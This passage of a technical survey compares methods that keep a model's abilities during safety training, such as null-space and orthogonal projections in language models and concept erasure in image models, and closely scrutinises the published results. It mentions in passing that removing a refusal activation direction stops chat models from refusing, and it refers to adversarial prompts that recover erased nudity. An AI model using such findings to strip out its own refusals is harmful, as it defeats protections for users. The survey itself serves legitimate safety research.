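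Sun and colleagues also compared OGPSA with Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), an older method that, like NSPO, protects directions found in stored layer inputs. After SFT on Qwen, the two methods gave similar results on most tests. GPM scored 61.92 on IFEval and 73.00 on MMLU, compared with 63.03 and 73.21 for OGPSA. The GPM model refused toxic WildChat requests slightly more often, while OGPSA scored slightly higher on StrongREJECT. OGPSA's lead of 6.4 points in average gain comes entirely from SimpleQA, where GPM scored 1.06 and OGPSA 3.61. Protecting gradient directions therefore has no clear general advantage over protecting activation directions.

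### NSPO in reinforcement learning

Niu and colleagues added null-space projection to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the ones that score above the group's average. They took the reward from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 11,000 safety prompts, and the only general data they used were the 1,000 examples that define the projection.

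They tested each model on seven safety benchmarks and seven capability benchmarks over three runs. The table shows a selection. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful answers, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model. The baselines are DPO with safety labels, BFPO, and W-DOOR. BFPO trains on helpfulness and safety preferences together, and W-DOOR combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers.

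| Model and method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 7.50 | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 96.15 |
| Llama, DPO | 5.67 | 14.83 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 93.60 |
| Llama, BFPO | 4.16 | 29.73 | 63.98 | 78.32 | 97.20 |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 62.50 | 71.11 | 91.61 |
| Llama, NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 93.23 |
| Qwen, before | 13.83 | 41.88 | 71.71 | 81.65 | 94.35 |
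| Qwen, DPO | 18.33 | 40.91 | 71.35 | 80.67 | 94.47 |
| Qwen, BFPO | 11.33 | 34.31 | 71.72 | 83.85 | 95.22 |
| Qwen, W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 70.25 | 57.85 | 75.96 |
| Qwen, NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 71.74 | 81.96 | 94.33 |

NSPO had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of harmful answers on five of the seven safety benchmarks for each model. On Qwen, none of the seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama, the largest loss was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval. BFPO often scored slightly higher on capability but left the models much less safe.

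W-DOOR made Qwen about as safe as NSPO did, but it lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 24 points. Although safety is nearly matched, the comparison does not isolate the effect of projection because the two methods also use different training objectives.

A fairer test compares NSPO with GRPO, with and without GRPO's usual KL penalty. Niu and colleagues found that GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but considerably reduced their general ability. With the penalty, the models kept their ability but were much less safe. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with projection, did well on both safety and general ability, which is good evidence that the projection itself reduces the alignment tax.

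Niu and colleagues show only one KL penalty strength, so their comparison is weaker evidence that projection beats a well-chosen penalty. A different strength might have given a better balance. They also report the strength inconsistently, as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in their list of settings.

NSPO also added little computing time. On Llama, a training step took 85 seconds with NSPO, 81 seconds with neither projection nor penalty, and 108 seconds with the penalty. NSPO used about 3 gigabytes more memory than the version with neither.

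Niu and colleagues describe NSPO as data-efficient because it used only 40% of the safety dataset, while the baselines used all of it. Training Qwen on the full dataset changed little. The rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 21.82% to 20.68%, and the GSM8K score fell from 83.17 to 82.56. But the baselines and GRPO without projection might also have done well with less data. Needing little data may therefore be a strength of reinforcement learning in general.

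### How much the projection matrix matters

The reference text and the eigenvalue threshold determine which directions NSPO protects, but they affected the results on Qwen much less than the theory suggests. Qwen's average over the seven capability benchmarks was 58.9 before training and between 58.8 and 59.4 after training in every version that Niu and colleagues tried.

They built the matrix from programming, mathematics or general text, or from a mixture. Qwen scored 83.17 on GSM8K when the matrix was built from programming text alone and 82.94 when it was built from mathematics text alone. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, lowered the average capability score by only 0.2 points. It also lowered the average rate of harmful answers across six safety benchmarks from 4.7% to 4.2%, as expected for a looser constraint.

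The results on Qwen also don't clearly show the trade-off between safety and ability that Niu and colleagues report as sample size changes. With 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples, average capability scores were 58.8, 59.3 and 59.2, and average rates of harmful answers were 4.1%, 4.9% and 4.5%.

Different kinds of text may use many of the same directions, so any one kind would protect most abilities. Or this training run may have lowered scores on these benchmarks very little even without projection. Full results for GRPO without projection on the same seven benchmarks would help readers choose between these explanations, but Niu and colleagues show that comparison only in a plot of five.

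They also plotted how training moved the weights and the internal representations. NSPO appeared to move the weights further than GRPO, but it shifted the representations of general prompts less than GRPO without the penalty. This would fit the idea that the direction of an update matters more than its size. But the plots are only suggestive, because they use t-SNE, a visualisation method that does not reliably preserve distances.

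NSPO's reward depends only on safety, so a model could in principle be rewarded for refusing everything. The AlpacaEval scores show that this did not happen on ordinary instructions. Niu and colleagues report no results for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are a harder test.

### OrthAlign and successive alignment goals

OGPSA and NSPO protect abilities that a model already has. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead protect one stage of alignment from the next. They trained models with DPO to be harmless, then helpful, then truthful, using rank-16 LoRA for each stage.

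After the harmlessness stage, OrthAlign computes the singular value decomposition of the safety update and finds output directions that the update hardly uses. It then confines the next update to some of these directions. To decide how many, it strengthens candidate directions in the safety update and measures how far the model's reward on safety data falls. It chooses the largest number of directions for which the model keeps at least two thirds of that reward.

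The table compares OrthAlign with ordinary DPO after all three stages. It shows the percentage of harmless answers to AdvBench's harmful requests, the helpfulness win rate on AlpacaEval, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are the datasets for the last two stages.

| Model and data | Harmless: DPO | Harmless: OrthAlign | Helpful: DPO | Helpful: OrthAlign | Truthful: DPO | Truthful: OrthAlign |
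|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 52.69 | 87.30 | 70.93 | 71.57 | 67.03 | 66.58 |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 51.92 | 91.34 | 72.91 | 68.83 | 66.50 | 67.69 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.11 | 78.00 | 72.91 | 75.51 | 66.55 | 65.28 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.23 | 88.12 | 73.16 | 67.08 | 66.01 | 65.34 |

OrthAlign preserved far more of the safety training. Helpfulness was no lower with UltraFeedback, but it was four to six points lower with HelpSteer2. The projection also improved other methods. When Lin and colleagues added it to MODPO, which trains for several goals at once, the share of harmless answers rose from 48.46% to 79.32% and the helpfulness win rate from 67.95% to 71.02%.

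The number of permitted directions mostly affected safety. As Lin and colleagues raised it from 12 to 26, the share of harmless answers fell from 93.80% to 81.34%. Helpfulness stayed between about 64% and 66% from 14 directions onward, so learning to be more helpful evidently did not require many directions.

These experiments measure how much safety survives later training, which is the reverse of the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues also tried the order that resembles safety fine-tuning, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. OrthAlign then scored 61.87 on helpfulness and 92.69 on harmlessness, compared with 71.12 and 88.07 in the opposite order. Each score was higher when its goal was trained second, even though the projection restricts the second update to protect the first goal.

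The protection is incomplete partly because OrthAlign restricts the output side of the update. The new update cannot change the layer's output in the directions that the safety update uses most, but it can still change the output in other directions when the model receives a harmful request. NSPO restricts the input side, so its update hardly changes the layer's output for the protected inputs. Lin and colleagues did not test general knowledge, mathematics or programming, so OrthAlign's effect on these abilities is unknown.

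### Rotated updates in preference training

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), applied rotations to DPO. They found that DPO raised the hyperspherical energy of the layers they examined, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it. The increase was larger when DPO's KL constraint was weaker. They suspected that the changed angles between neurons caused the repetitive, overlong answers and the forgetting that DPO can produce.

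The RoPO method rotates the neurons of the query and value matrices in the attention layers, using Householder and Givens matrices. It also trains the length of each neuron, which changes some of the singular values but not the angles between neurons. RoPO trains 0.015% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B on eight question-answering tasks about common sense and school science. They then trained it to follow instructions and applied preference training with UltraFeedback. The new-task column gives the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

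| Method | Average accuracy on the eight old tasks (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the old tasks | 85.0 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 11.6 |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0 | 9.4 |
| IPO | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| RoPO | 85.4 | 13.7 |

DPO lowered the average score on the old tasks by only 1.2 points, so there was little forgetting for RoPO to prevent. LoRA also prevented it, as did IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss and no constraint on the shape of the update. RoPO had a larger advantage on the new task, where it scored 4.3 points higher than LoRA and 2.1 points higher than ordinary DPO.

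A second experiment used mathematics data. DPO and RoPO both reached 77.3 on GSM8K, and LoRA reached 76.8. On the science test ARC, the score was 58.9 before preference training, 57.2 after DPO, 58.2 with LoRA and 58.7 with RoPO. RoPO again ranks best overall, but the differences are small.

Some of the larger losses in the question-answering experiment occurred because models failed to answer properly. R-DPO, which adds a penalty for long answers, scored 25.3% on BoolQ, where guessing between yes and no would give about 50%. An earlier version of the work, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), reports that some models gave the content of an option instead of its label or replied that they did not know.

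The earlier version also lists an instruction-trained model that averages only 57.9 on the old tasks. It is unclear whether preference training started from this model. If it did, instruction training had caused a large drop that preference training then reversed, and the table would provide little evidence about forgetting caused by DPO.

In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues tested whether the angles between neurons matter by multiplying the weights by the rotation from the other side, which mixes the neurons and changes those angles. This lowered the scores on three instruction-following tests by 2.5 points on average. Keeping the neuron lengths fixed lowered them by 5.4 points. Being free to change the lengths therefore helped more than preserving the angles. Both ablations measured how well the model learned the new task, so they do not show whether fixed angles protect old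 knowledge.

RoPO is only indirect evidence that rotations would reduce the safety tax, because none of its experiments measured harmful answers or refusals. Safety training might also affect a model differently from training on UltraFeedback, which rewards helpful answers, because refusal training rewards declining a request.

### OFT and BOFT in refusal training

A literature search found no experiment that used OFT or BOFT to train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the search was a single query, so such an experiment may exist.

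Related work has other aims. Zhao and colleagues measured how much general ability a model keeps after rotation-based training on mathematics rather than safety. *Governance-Aware Hybrid Fine-Tuning for Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses BOFT as one part of a method for adapting multilingual models. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of keeping a model safe during later fine-tuning.

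No one has directly tested whether OFT preserves more capability than LoRA during refusal training. The best evidence for now comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where results conflict, so developers have no strong reason to expect that OFT would preserve more.

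## Experiments on removing unsafe content from image models

Rotations have been tested more directly for safety in image models than in language models, because one research group has used a rotation to remove unwanted content. This task, called concept erasure, involves changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, but still draws everything else as before. Many experiments instead erase ordinary objects, painters' styles or celebrities, because a classifier can easily check whether these are gone.

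### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The prompt steers every step through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding c, which is a list of numbers. As Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, explain, two weight matrices then turn the embedding into a key and a value:

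k = Wₖc and v = Wᵥc

Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query q. The dot product of q and a token's key k determines how strongly that token affects the region, and the region receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. Editing Wₖ or Wᵥ therefore changes how a word affects the picture, but it leaves the other weights unchanged, so the model can still draw the same thing without the word.

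The choice of weights matters as much as the shape of the update. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, erased Van Gogh's style by fine-tuning only the cross-attention weights, and other painters' styles barely changed. Fine-tuning the other weights instead also removed parts of his style from those painters' pictures. For nudity they preferred this wider effect, because a prompt can produce nudity without mentioning it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also found that fine-tuning outside cross-attention removed nudity much more thoroughly.

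### Scoring an erasure

To test an erasure, researchers prompt the model for the erased concept and count how often a classifier still recognises it in the resulting pictures. They do the same for other concepts, which should stay recognisable. They also generate pictures from ordinary captions, usually from the MS-COCO collection, and compute two general scores. A higher CLIP score means a picture matches its prompt better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of pictures after an image-recognition network has converted them to features, and a lower FID means the sets are more alike.

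A model's FID depends on which pictures its output is compared with. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased nudity with unconstrained fine-tuning and measured an FID of 14.16 against real photographs, slightly better than the original model's 14.49. But the fine-tuned model's FID against the original model's pictures was 3.73, twice that of their own method. So a model can change considerably without scoring worse against photographs. FID also rises when researchers generate fewer pictures, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

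### Damage to other concepts

Two benchmarks from groups that were not promoting an erasure method showed much more damage than the methods' developers had reported. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun et al., 2025) introduced EraseBench, which erases a concept such as "cat" and then prompts for similar ones such as "tiger". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduced SEE, a benchmark of 5,056 prompts that combine 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion v1.4 images in which a classifier recognised the requested concept. ESD fine-tunes the model freely, UCE computes an edit directly, MACE uses LoRA, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

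| Method | EraseBench: erased objects | EraseBench: similar objects | SEE: erased concepts | SEE: other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 24.7 | 54.9 |

UCE kept the most of the other concepts on both benchmarks. On EraseBench it also erased the least, so part of its advantage there comes from weaker erasure. The comparison with ESD on SEE is fairer, because UCE erased slightly more than ESD and still kept 13 points more of the other concepts.

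Even UCE made pictures worse in ways that recognition tests do not measure. Amara and colleagues scored pictures for visible distortions using a model trained on human ratings, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. For concepts similar to "cat", the score fell from 87.7 before erasure to between 72 and 75 after erasure with UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn. In side-by-side comparisons, eleven people also preferred the quality of the original model's pictures to that of UCE's.

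The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. Erasing almost any concept harmed those that the model already drew poorly.

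Erasure can also be incomplete. After Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for its members, such as "car", still produced them more than 80% of the time for most categories. Erasure also made the model apply attributes to the wrong object more often. For example, when a prompt described an erased object as wooden and also asked for a bird, the bird could turn out wooden. Such errors occurred in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

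Explicitly protecting similar concepts helps only partly. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added "tiger" and "panther" to the concepts to retain, pictures of tigers and panthers improved but kept some distortions, and cats began to reappear. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tension between avoiding side effects and resisting prompts designed to recover the erased concept.

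### Free fine-tuning and additive edits

ESD needs only the name of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture x twice, once with the concept c as the prompt and once with no prompt. ESD then trains the edited model so that its prediction for c becomes

ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where ε(x, c) and ε(x) are the two frozen predictions. The bracket is the push that the concept gives the picture, and training reverses it. The factor η controls the strength, and a stronger push costs more ability. With η at 1, 3 and 10, ESD removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nude pictures, while the accuracy of pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

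Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues also erased ten object classes one at a time. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, and recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When they erased "French horn", recognition of the other nine was only 49.4%.

UCE does not train at all. Let the columns of E be the embeddings of the concepts to erase, those of A the embeddings of their replacements, called anchors, and those of R the embeddings of concepts to retain. An anchor for "Snoopy" might be "dog". UCE chooses the new matrix W that minimises

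‖WE − W₀A‖² + ‖WR − W₀R‖²

The first term makes the erased words behave like their anchors, and the second keeps the retained words as they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = W₀(AEᵀ + RRᵀ)(EEᵀ + RRᵀ)⁻¹

provided the inverse exists. Subtracting W₀ shows the shape of the update:

ΔW = W₀(A − E)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + RRᵀ)⁻¹

An edit's rank cannot exceed the number of embeddings it erases. An edit that erases a single concept therefore has rank one, like the safety update usᵀ in the two-by-two example, although nobody imposed a limit on rank.

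On the same ten object classes, UCE left the erased class recognisable in 2.6% of pictures and the others in 79.8%. The comparison with ESD is confounded because this version of ESD changed the weights outside cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues made a better comparison on nudity, where they also tested an ESD model that changed only cross-attention. It removed about as much nudity as UCE, but its pictures differed more from the original model's (an FID of 2.33, compared with 1.82 for UCE). At a similar level of safety, the computed edit did somewhat less damage than unconstrained fine-tuning of the same kind of weights.

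The advantage disappeared when the edits became large. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and retained the rest. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.32 to 30.08, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.06, and general image quality collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to produce good images. But the number of retained artists fell from 900 to 500 between these two tests, so having fewer artists explicitly protected may also have contributed.

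### LoRA and null-space edits

*MACE* (2024) combines a direct edit with LoRA. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), MACE first edits the key and value matrices with an objective like UCE's, which includes a weighted term for retained concepts. It then trains a separate LoRA module for each concept to be erased and merges the modules. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once but takes a lot of computation.

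On both independent benchmarks, MACE erased more than ESD and kept slightly more of the other concepts. This mildly supports a low-rank update over free fine-tuning, though the initial edit and the retained concepts may explain the result instead. LoRA did not prevent damage to concepts similar to the target. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) erased Snoopy and compared the edited models' pictures of Mickey Mouse with the original model's. The FID was 106 with MACE and 25 with UCE, although MACE also erased Snoopy more completely.

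Li, Wang and colleagues' own method, SPEED, adds an update to the model's weights. Like NSPO's updates, it is restricted to the null space of the protected inputs, here the embeddings of the retained words. The update therefore cannot change the edited weights' outputs for those words. UCE only penalizes such changes, so its small errors add up as it erases more concepts.

As with NSPO, protecting more inputs leaves less room for the edit, and in Stable Diffusion v1.4, 768 independent retained concepts would leave none. SPEED therefore keeps the retained set small and relevant:

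1. It computes the edit that would erase the target without any protection, and drops the retained concepts that this edit would change less than average.
2. It adds variants of the remaining concepts, made by shifting their embeddings in directions to which W₀ hardly responds.
3. It requires that the edit leave the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that opens every prompt exactly as they are.

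An experiment on erasing Van Gogh's style shows how much these steps matter. The table gives the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts, where a lower score means the style was erased more fully, and the average FID between the edited and original models' pictures in four other painters' styles.

| Method | Van Gogh (CLIP score) | Other painters (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.75 | – |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.46 |
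| Null space alone | 27.20 | 50.43 |
| Null space, third step | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| Null space, first and third steps | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| SPEED (all three steps) | 26.29 | 29.35 |

The null-space constraint alone changed images in the other painters' styles more than UCE did, though it also erased more. Choosing the retained concepts well lowered the FID by 21 points and also improved the erasure. Most of SPEED's advantage in this test therefore came from the data that defined the constraint.

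### A rotation computed in one step

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that additive edits do collateral damage because they change the lengths of neurons and the angles between them. Their method, OCE, replaces W₀ with QW₀, where Q is orthogonal. In its simplest form it has the same goals as UCE:

‖QW₀E − W₀A‖² + ‖QW₀R − W₀R‖²

Put W₀E and W₀R side by side in a matrix X, and W₀A and W₀R side by side in a matrix Y. The problem is then to rotate X as close to Y as possible, which mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since Q does not change the size of X,

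‖QX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·tr(QᵀM), with M = YXᵀ

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes tr(QᵀM) as large as possible. With the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ,

tr(QᵀM) = tr(ZS), with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed one. The trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives

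Q = UVᵀ

M equals W₀(AEᵀ + RRᵀ)W₀ᵀ. The matrix in brackets also appears in UCE's solution, so both methods use the same information about erased and retained concepts but allow different kinds of update. If there is nothing to erase, M is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so Q = I is a solution. The retained concepts therefore limit how far the erased concepts rotate the weights.

A rotation cannot satisfy both goals as fully as an additive edit can. Suppose W₀ is the two-by-two identity matrix, "cat" has the embedding (0, 1), and "dog", at (1, 0), is both the anchor and a retained concept. UCE moves cat exactly onto dog and leaves dog in place. A rotation keeps the two at right angles, so moving cat onto dog would also move dog. The best compromise turns both by 45 degrees, so cat lands at (0.71, 0.71) and dog at (0.71, −0.71). Real embeddings have far more dimensions and similar concepts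 lie closer together, so the required turn is smaller. But Sun, Yu and colleagues list as a limitation that an erased concept may end up between its old meaning and the anchor.

When many concepts are erased at once, their individual erasure goals conflict. The full version of OCE therefore treats the erased concepts as a subspace. It turns their keys away from the parts that the anchors do not share, without requiring each key to match its anchor. It still treats retained concepts individually, using neighbours of the erased concepts and a general term that averages over the tokens of 30,000 ordinary captions. Three weights balance erasure, neighbours and general captions.

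### Objects, styles and celebrities

Sun, Yu and colleagues erased each of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over the ten, a classifier still recognised the erased class in 2.7% of pictures with OCE, compared with 8.5% for MACE, 12.8% for SPEED, 13.5% for UCE and 18.2% for ESD. It recognised the other classes in 98.6% of pictures with OCE, the same as with the original model, and in 98.4% with UCE and SPEED. OCE's main advantage here was that it erased classes more completely. The test could hardly have shown it preserving the other classes much better than UCE and SPEED did, because classes such as "ship" and "frog" are easy to tell apart and the prompts were very simple.

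The results on painters' styles were mixed. With Van Gogh and Monet, OCE erased slightly more of the style than SPEED and had a slightly lower FID on ordinary captions (7.15 against 7.49 for Van Gogh, and 7.30 against 7.51 for Monet). With Picasso, OCE erased considerably more, but its FID was higher, at 8.57 against 7.52. ESD erased Van Gogh and Monet most thoroughly, but its FID was above 13.

The hardest test removed 100 celebrities at once and checked whether the model could still draw 100 others. Li, Wang and colleagues had run the same kind of test with SPEED. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the requested person, and the FID on ordinary captions from the OCE study.

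| Method | SPEED study: erased | SPEED study: others | OCE study: erased | OCE study: others | OCE study: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.18 | 89.66 | 99.17 | 97.51 | – |
| ESD | – | – | 18.84 | 24.16 | 17.24 |
| UCE | 0.00 | 20.92 | 58.67 | 76.79 | 28.07 |
| MACE | 4.80 | 80.20 | 8.02 | 91.60 | 20.92 |
| SPEED | 5.87 | 85.54 | 5.21 | 92.67 | 18.40 |
| OCE | – | – | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 |

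OCE had the best combination of erasure and preservation, but its lead over SPEED is small. With 500 pictures of other celebrities, the difference between 94.42% and 92.67% is about nine pictures, which could be chance. The FIDs are practically equal. The 100 other celebrities appear to be the ones the researchers told OCE to retain, so the test is weak evidence of how well OCE preserves celebrities who weren't on that list.

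The two studies' results for UCE are so different that neither is a reliable baseline. In one, UCE erased every target but ruined the model, while in the other it left more than half of the targets recognisable. A well-chosen setting might lie between these extremes. FID needs a second measure, because ESD had the lowest FID in the table even though the model could draw only a quarter of the other celebrities.

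### Nudity

The nudity tests are the most similar to safety training. Sun, Yu and colleagues used I2P, a set of prompts that often lead to inappropriate pictures the user didn't ask for, and two sets of attack prompts, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity. For the last two rows, they also used adversarial editing, which involves repeatedly searching for an embedding that brings the concept back and erasing that embedding too.

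| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 63 | 98 | – |
| MACE | 21 | 4 | 5 | 52.78 |
| UCE | 24 | 38 | 39 | 38.60 |
| SPEED | 20 | 24 | 20 | 37.82 |
| OCE | 11 | 12 | 5 | 38.31 |
| SPEED, adversarial | 10 | 1 | 0 | 39.51 |
| OCE, adversarial | 5 | 1 | 0 | 39.73 |

Without adversarial editing, OCE produced about half as much nudity as SPEED on I2P, and its FID was only half a point higher. UCE's FID was almost the same as OCE's. The three FIDs were computed from only 1,000 captions and are within 0.8 points of each other, so they provide no evidence that the rotation preserved image quality better than additive edits. The results suggest instead that OCE removed more nudity for about the same loss of quality.

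This pattern held on FLUX.1, a newer model with a different architecture. OCE and ESD both reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 44% to 23%, but the FID was 26.29 with OCE and 55.43 with ESD. Because safety on I2P was equal, this is good evidence that OCE works better than unconstrained fine-tuning on FLUX.1. With UCE, 30% of the prompts produced nudity and the FID was 30.41. Success on FLUX.1 may not carry over to other newer models, since *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that direct edits to all cross-attention weights frequently fail on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

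### How much the rotation contributes

Sun, Yu and colleagues support their geometric argument with a small experiment on the prompt "cat". Halving all the key and value weights hardly changed the pictures. Rotating every neuron separately ruined them. Rotating all neurons together by a small amount preserved the pictures' quality but changed what kind of thing they showed. They conclude that the neurons' directions encode meaning and that the angles between neurons encode general drawing ability.

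But the shared rotation changed what "cat" produced even though it preserved every length and angle that OCE preserves. A rotation chosen without regard to "dog" could therefore also change what "dog" produces.

OCE also preserves a different geometry from OFT. Sun, Yu and colleagues treat the columns of W₀ as neurons, but each entry of a key comes from a row of W₀, and Q mixes the rows. OCE is therefore the output rotation from the two-by-two example, which brought the neurons closer together. It preserves the length of each key and the angles between the keys of different words. But cross-attention depends on the dot products between keys and the picture's queries, and OCE leaves the queries unchanged. In a layer with a single attention head, rotating the queries by the same Q would keep every dot product the same and erase nothing. A retained word is preserved only if Q hardly moves its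 key, which the objective has to ensure.

Sun, Yu and colleagues' variants of OCE show how much the results depend on the objective. All the versions in this table use an exactly orthogonal Q, and all erased 100 celebrities.

| Version | Erased (%) | Others (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCE | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 |
| Same objective as UCE, each target matched to its anchor | 7.59 | 91.37 | 20.79 |
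| No general captions | 6.72 | 94.32 | 22.76 |
| Weight on general captions cut from 50 to 20 | 3.05 | 94.01 | 21.05 |
| Weight on retained celebrities cut from 3 to 1 | 1.84 | 89.57 | 18.63 |
| Weight on erasure raised from 900 to 1,200 | 2.03 | 89.73 | 19.69 |
| SPEED, for comparison | 5.21 | 92.67 | 18.40 |

A rotation with UCE's objective did worse than SPEED on all three measures. OCE did better than SPEED only when Sun, Yu and colleagues replaced matching individual concepts with subspace erasure. That change is separate from the rotation, and an additive edit could in principle use a similar objective.

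The retained concepts also contributed much to preservation. Removing the general captions raised the FID from 18.33 to 22.76, even though a penalty still discouraged Q from changing the weights. Lowering the weight on the retained celebrities reduced preservation by five points, nearly three times OCE's lead over SPEED, but improved erasure, so the choice of concept weights mainly sets the balance between the two. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared these concept weights on the same benchmark they used to report results, which gives OCE a further small advantage. Upman et al. (2026) similarly note in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that direct edits in general depend on an explicit set of concepts to preserve or on a penalty.

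The rotation may still help. OCE and UCE share an objective, but OCE kept 91.37% of the other celebrities, while UCE kept 76.79% and erased far fewer of its targets. A rotation cannot lengthen any key, so it prevents the runaway growth that an additive edit can cause when it has to meet many conflicting requirements. But Sun, Yu and colleagues ran UCE with its published default settings, whereas they ran OCE with tuned weights and the general captions. OCE also edits only the keys, while UCE edits both keys and values.

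To isolate the effect of the rotation, researchers would have to compare it with an additive edit that uses the same retained concepts, captions and subspace goal, changes the same matrices, and has its weights tuned as carefully. They would need to compare the two at equal levels of erasure, on concepts outside the retained set.

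## Whether trained models keep safety in separate weight directions

Low-rank and projected safety updates both rely on the assumption that safety in the trained model depends on only a few weight directions, and that other abilities use different ones.

### A refusal direction and high-rank updates

Most of the evidence that safety needs few directions comes from activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt and answers. In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on one or a few activation directions. Ponkshe and colleagues describe earlier findings that removing such a direction stops a model from refusing harmful prompts, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They also cite work that found several safety directions.

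This seems to conflict with the stable rank of about 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured in most layers after full safety fine-tuning. But stable rank describes everything that training changed, whether or not refusal depends on it. Suppose an update has one singular value of 1 and 4,000 singular values of 0.12. Its stable rank is

1 + 4,000 × 0.12² ≈ 59

even though its strongest direction is eight times as strong as any other. A rank-one update could keep only that direction and might still make the model safe.

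A low-rank update can also be enough to recognise many kinds of harmful request. If u is the refusal direction and s₁ and s₂ are inputs that signal two kinds of harm, then the update that maps both to refusal is us₁ᵀ + us₂ᵀ = u(s₁ + s₂)ᵀ, which has rank one. The rank grows when training also changes other outputs, such as the style of the answer or the way earlier layers represent the request.

A stable rank of 40 to 100 is also low compared with random noise. Many matrices in the 14-billion-weight model are 5,120 wide, and a square matrix of that width filled with independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,280. Full safety fine-tuning therefore produced fairly concentrated updates, though far from rank one.

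Gradients give similar evidence. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a study of repairing models that later fine-tuning made unsafe, reports that safety gradients have low rank and that the gradient from a single refusal example closely resembles the gradient from a whole batch. A single example's gradient tends to have low rank regardless of its content, because each token contributes only a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix. The similarity between examples is more informative, although it may partly reflect the similar wording of refusals.

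Even if safety needs few directions, other abilities may use the same ones. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive directions of a skill as the leading eigenvectors of its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. They expect each skill to have only a few because the curvature of a neural network's loss is usually concentrated in a few directions. The same reasoning applies to mathematics, and the definition doesn't require its sensitive directions to differ from those of safety.

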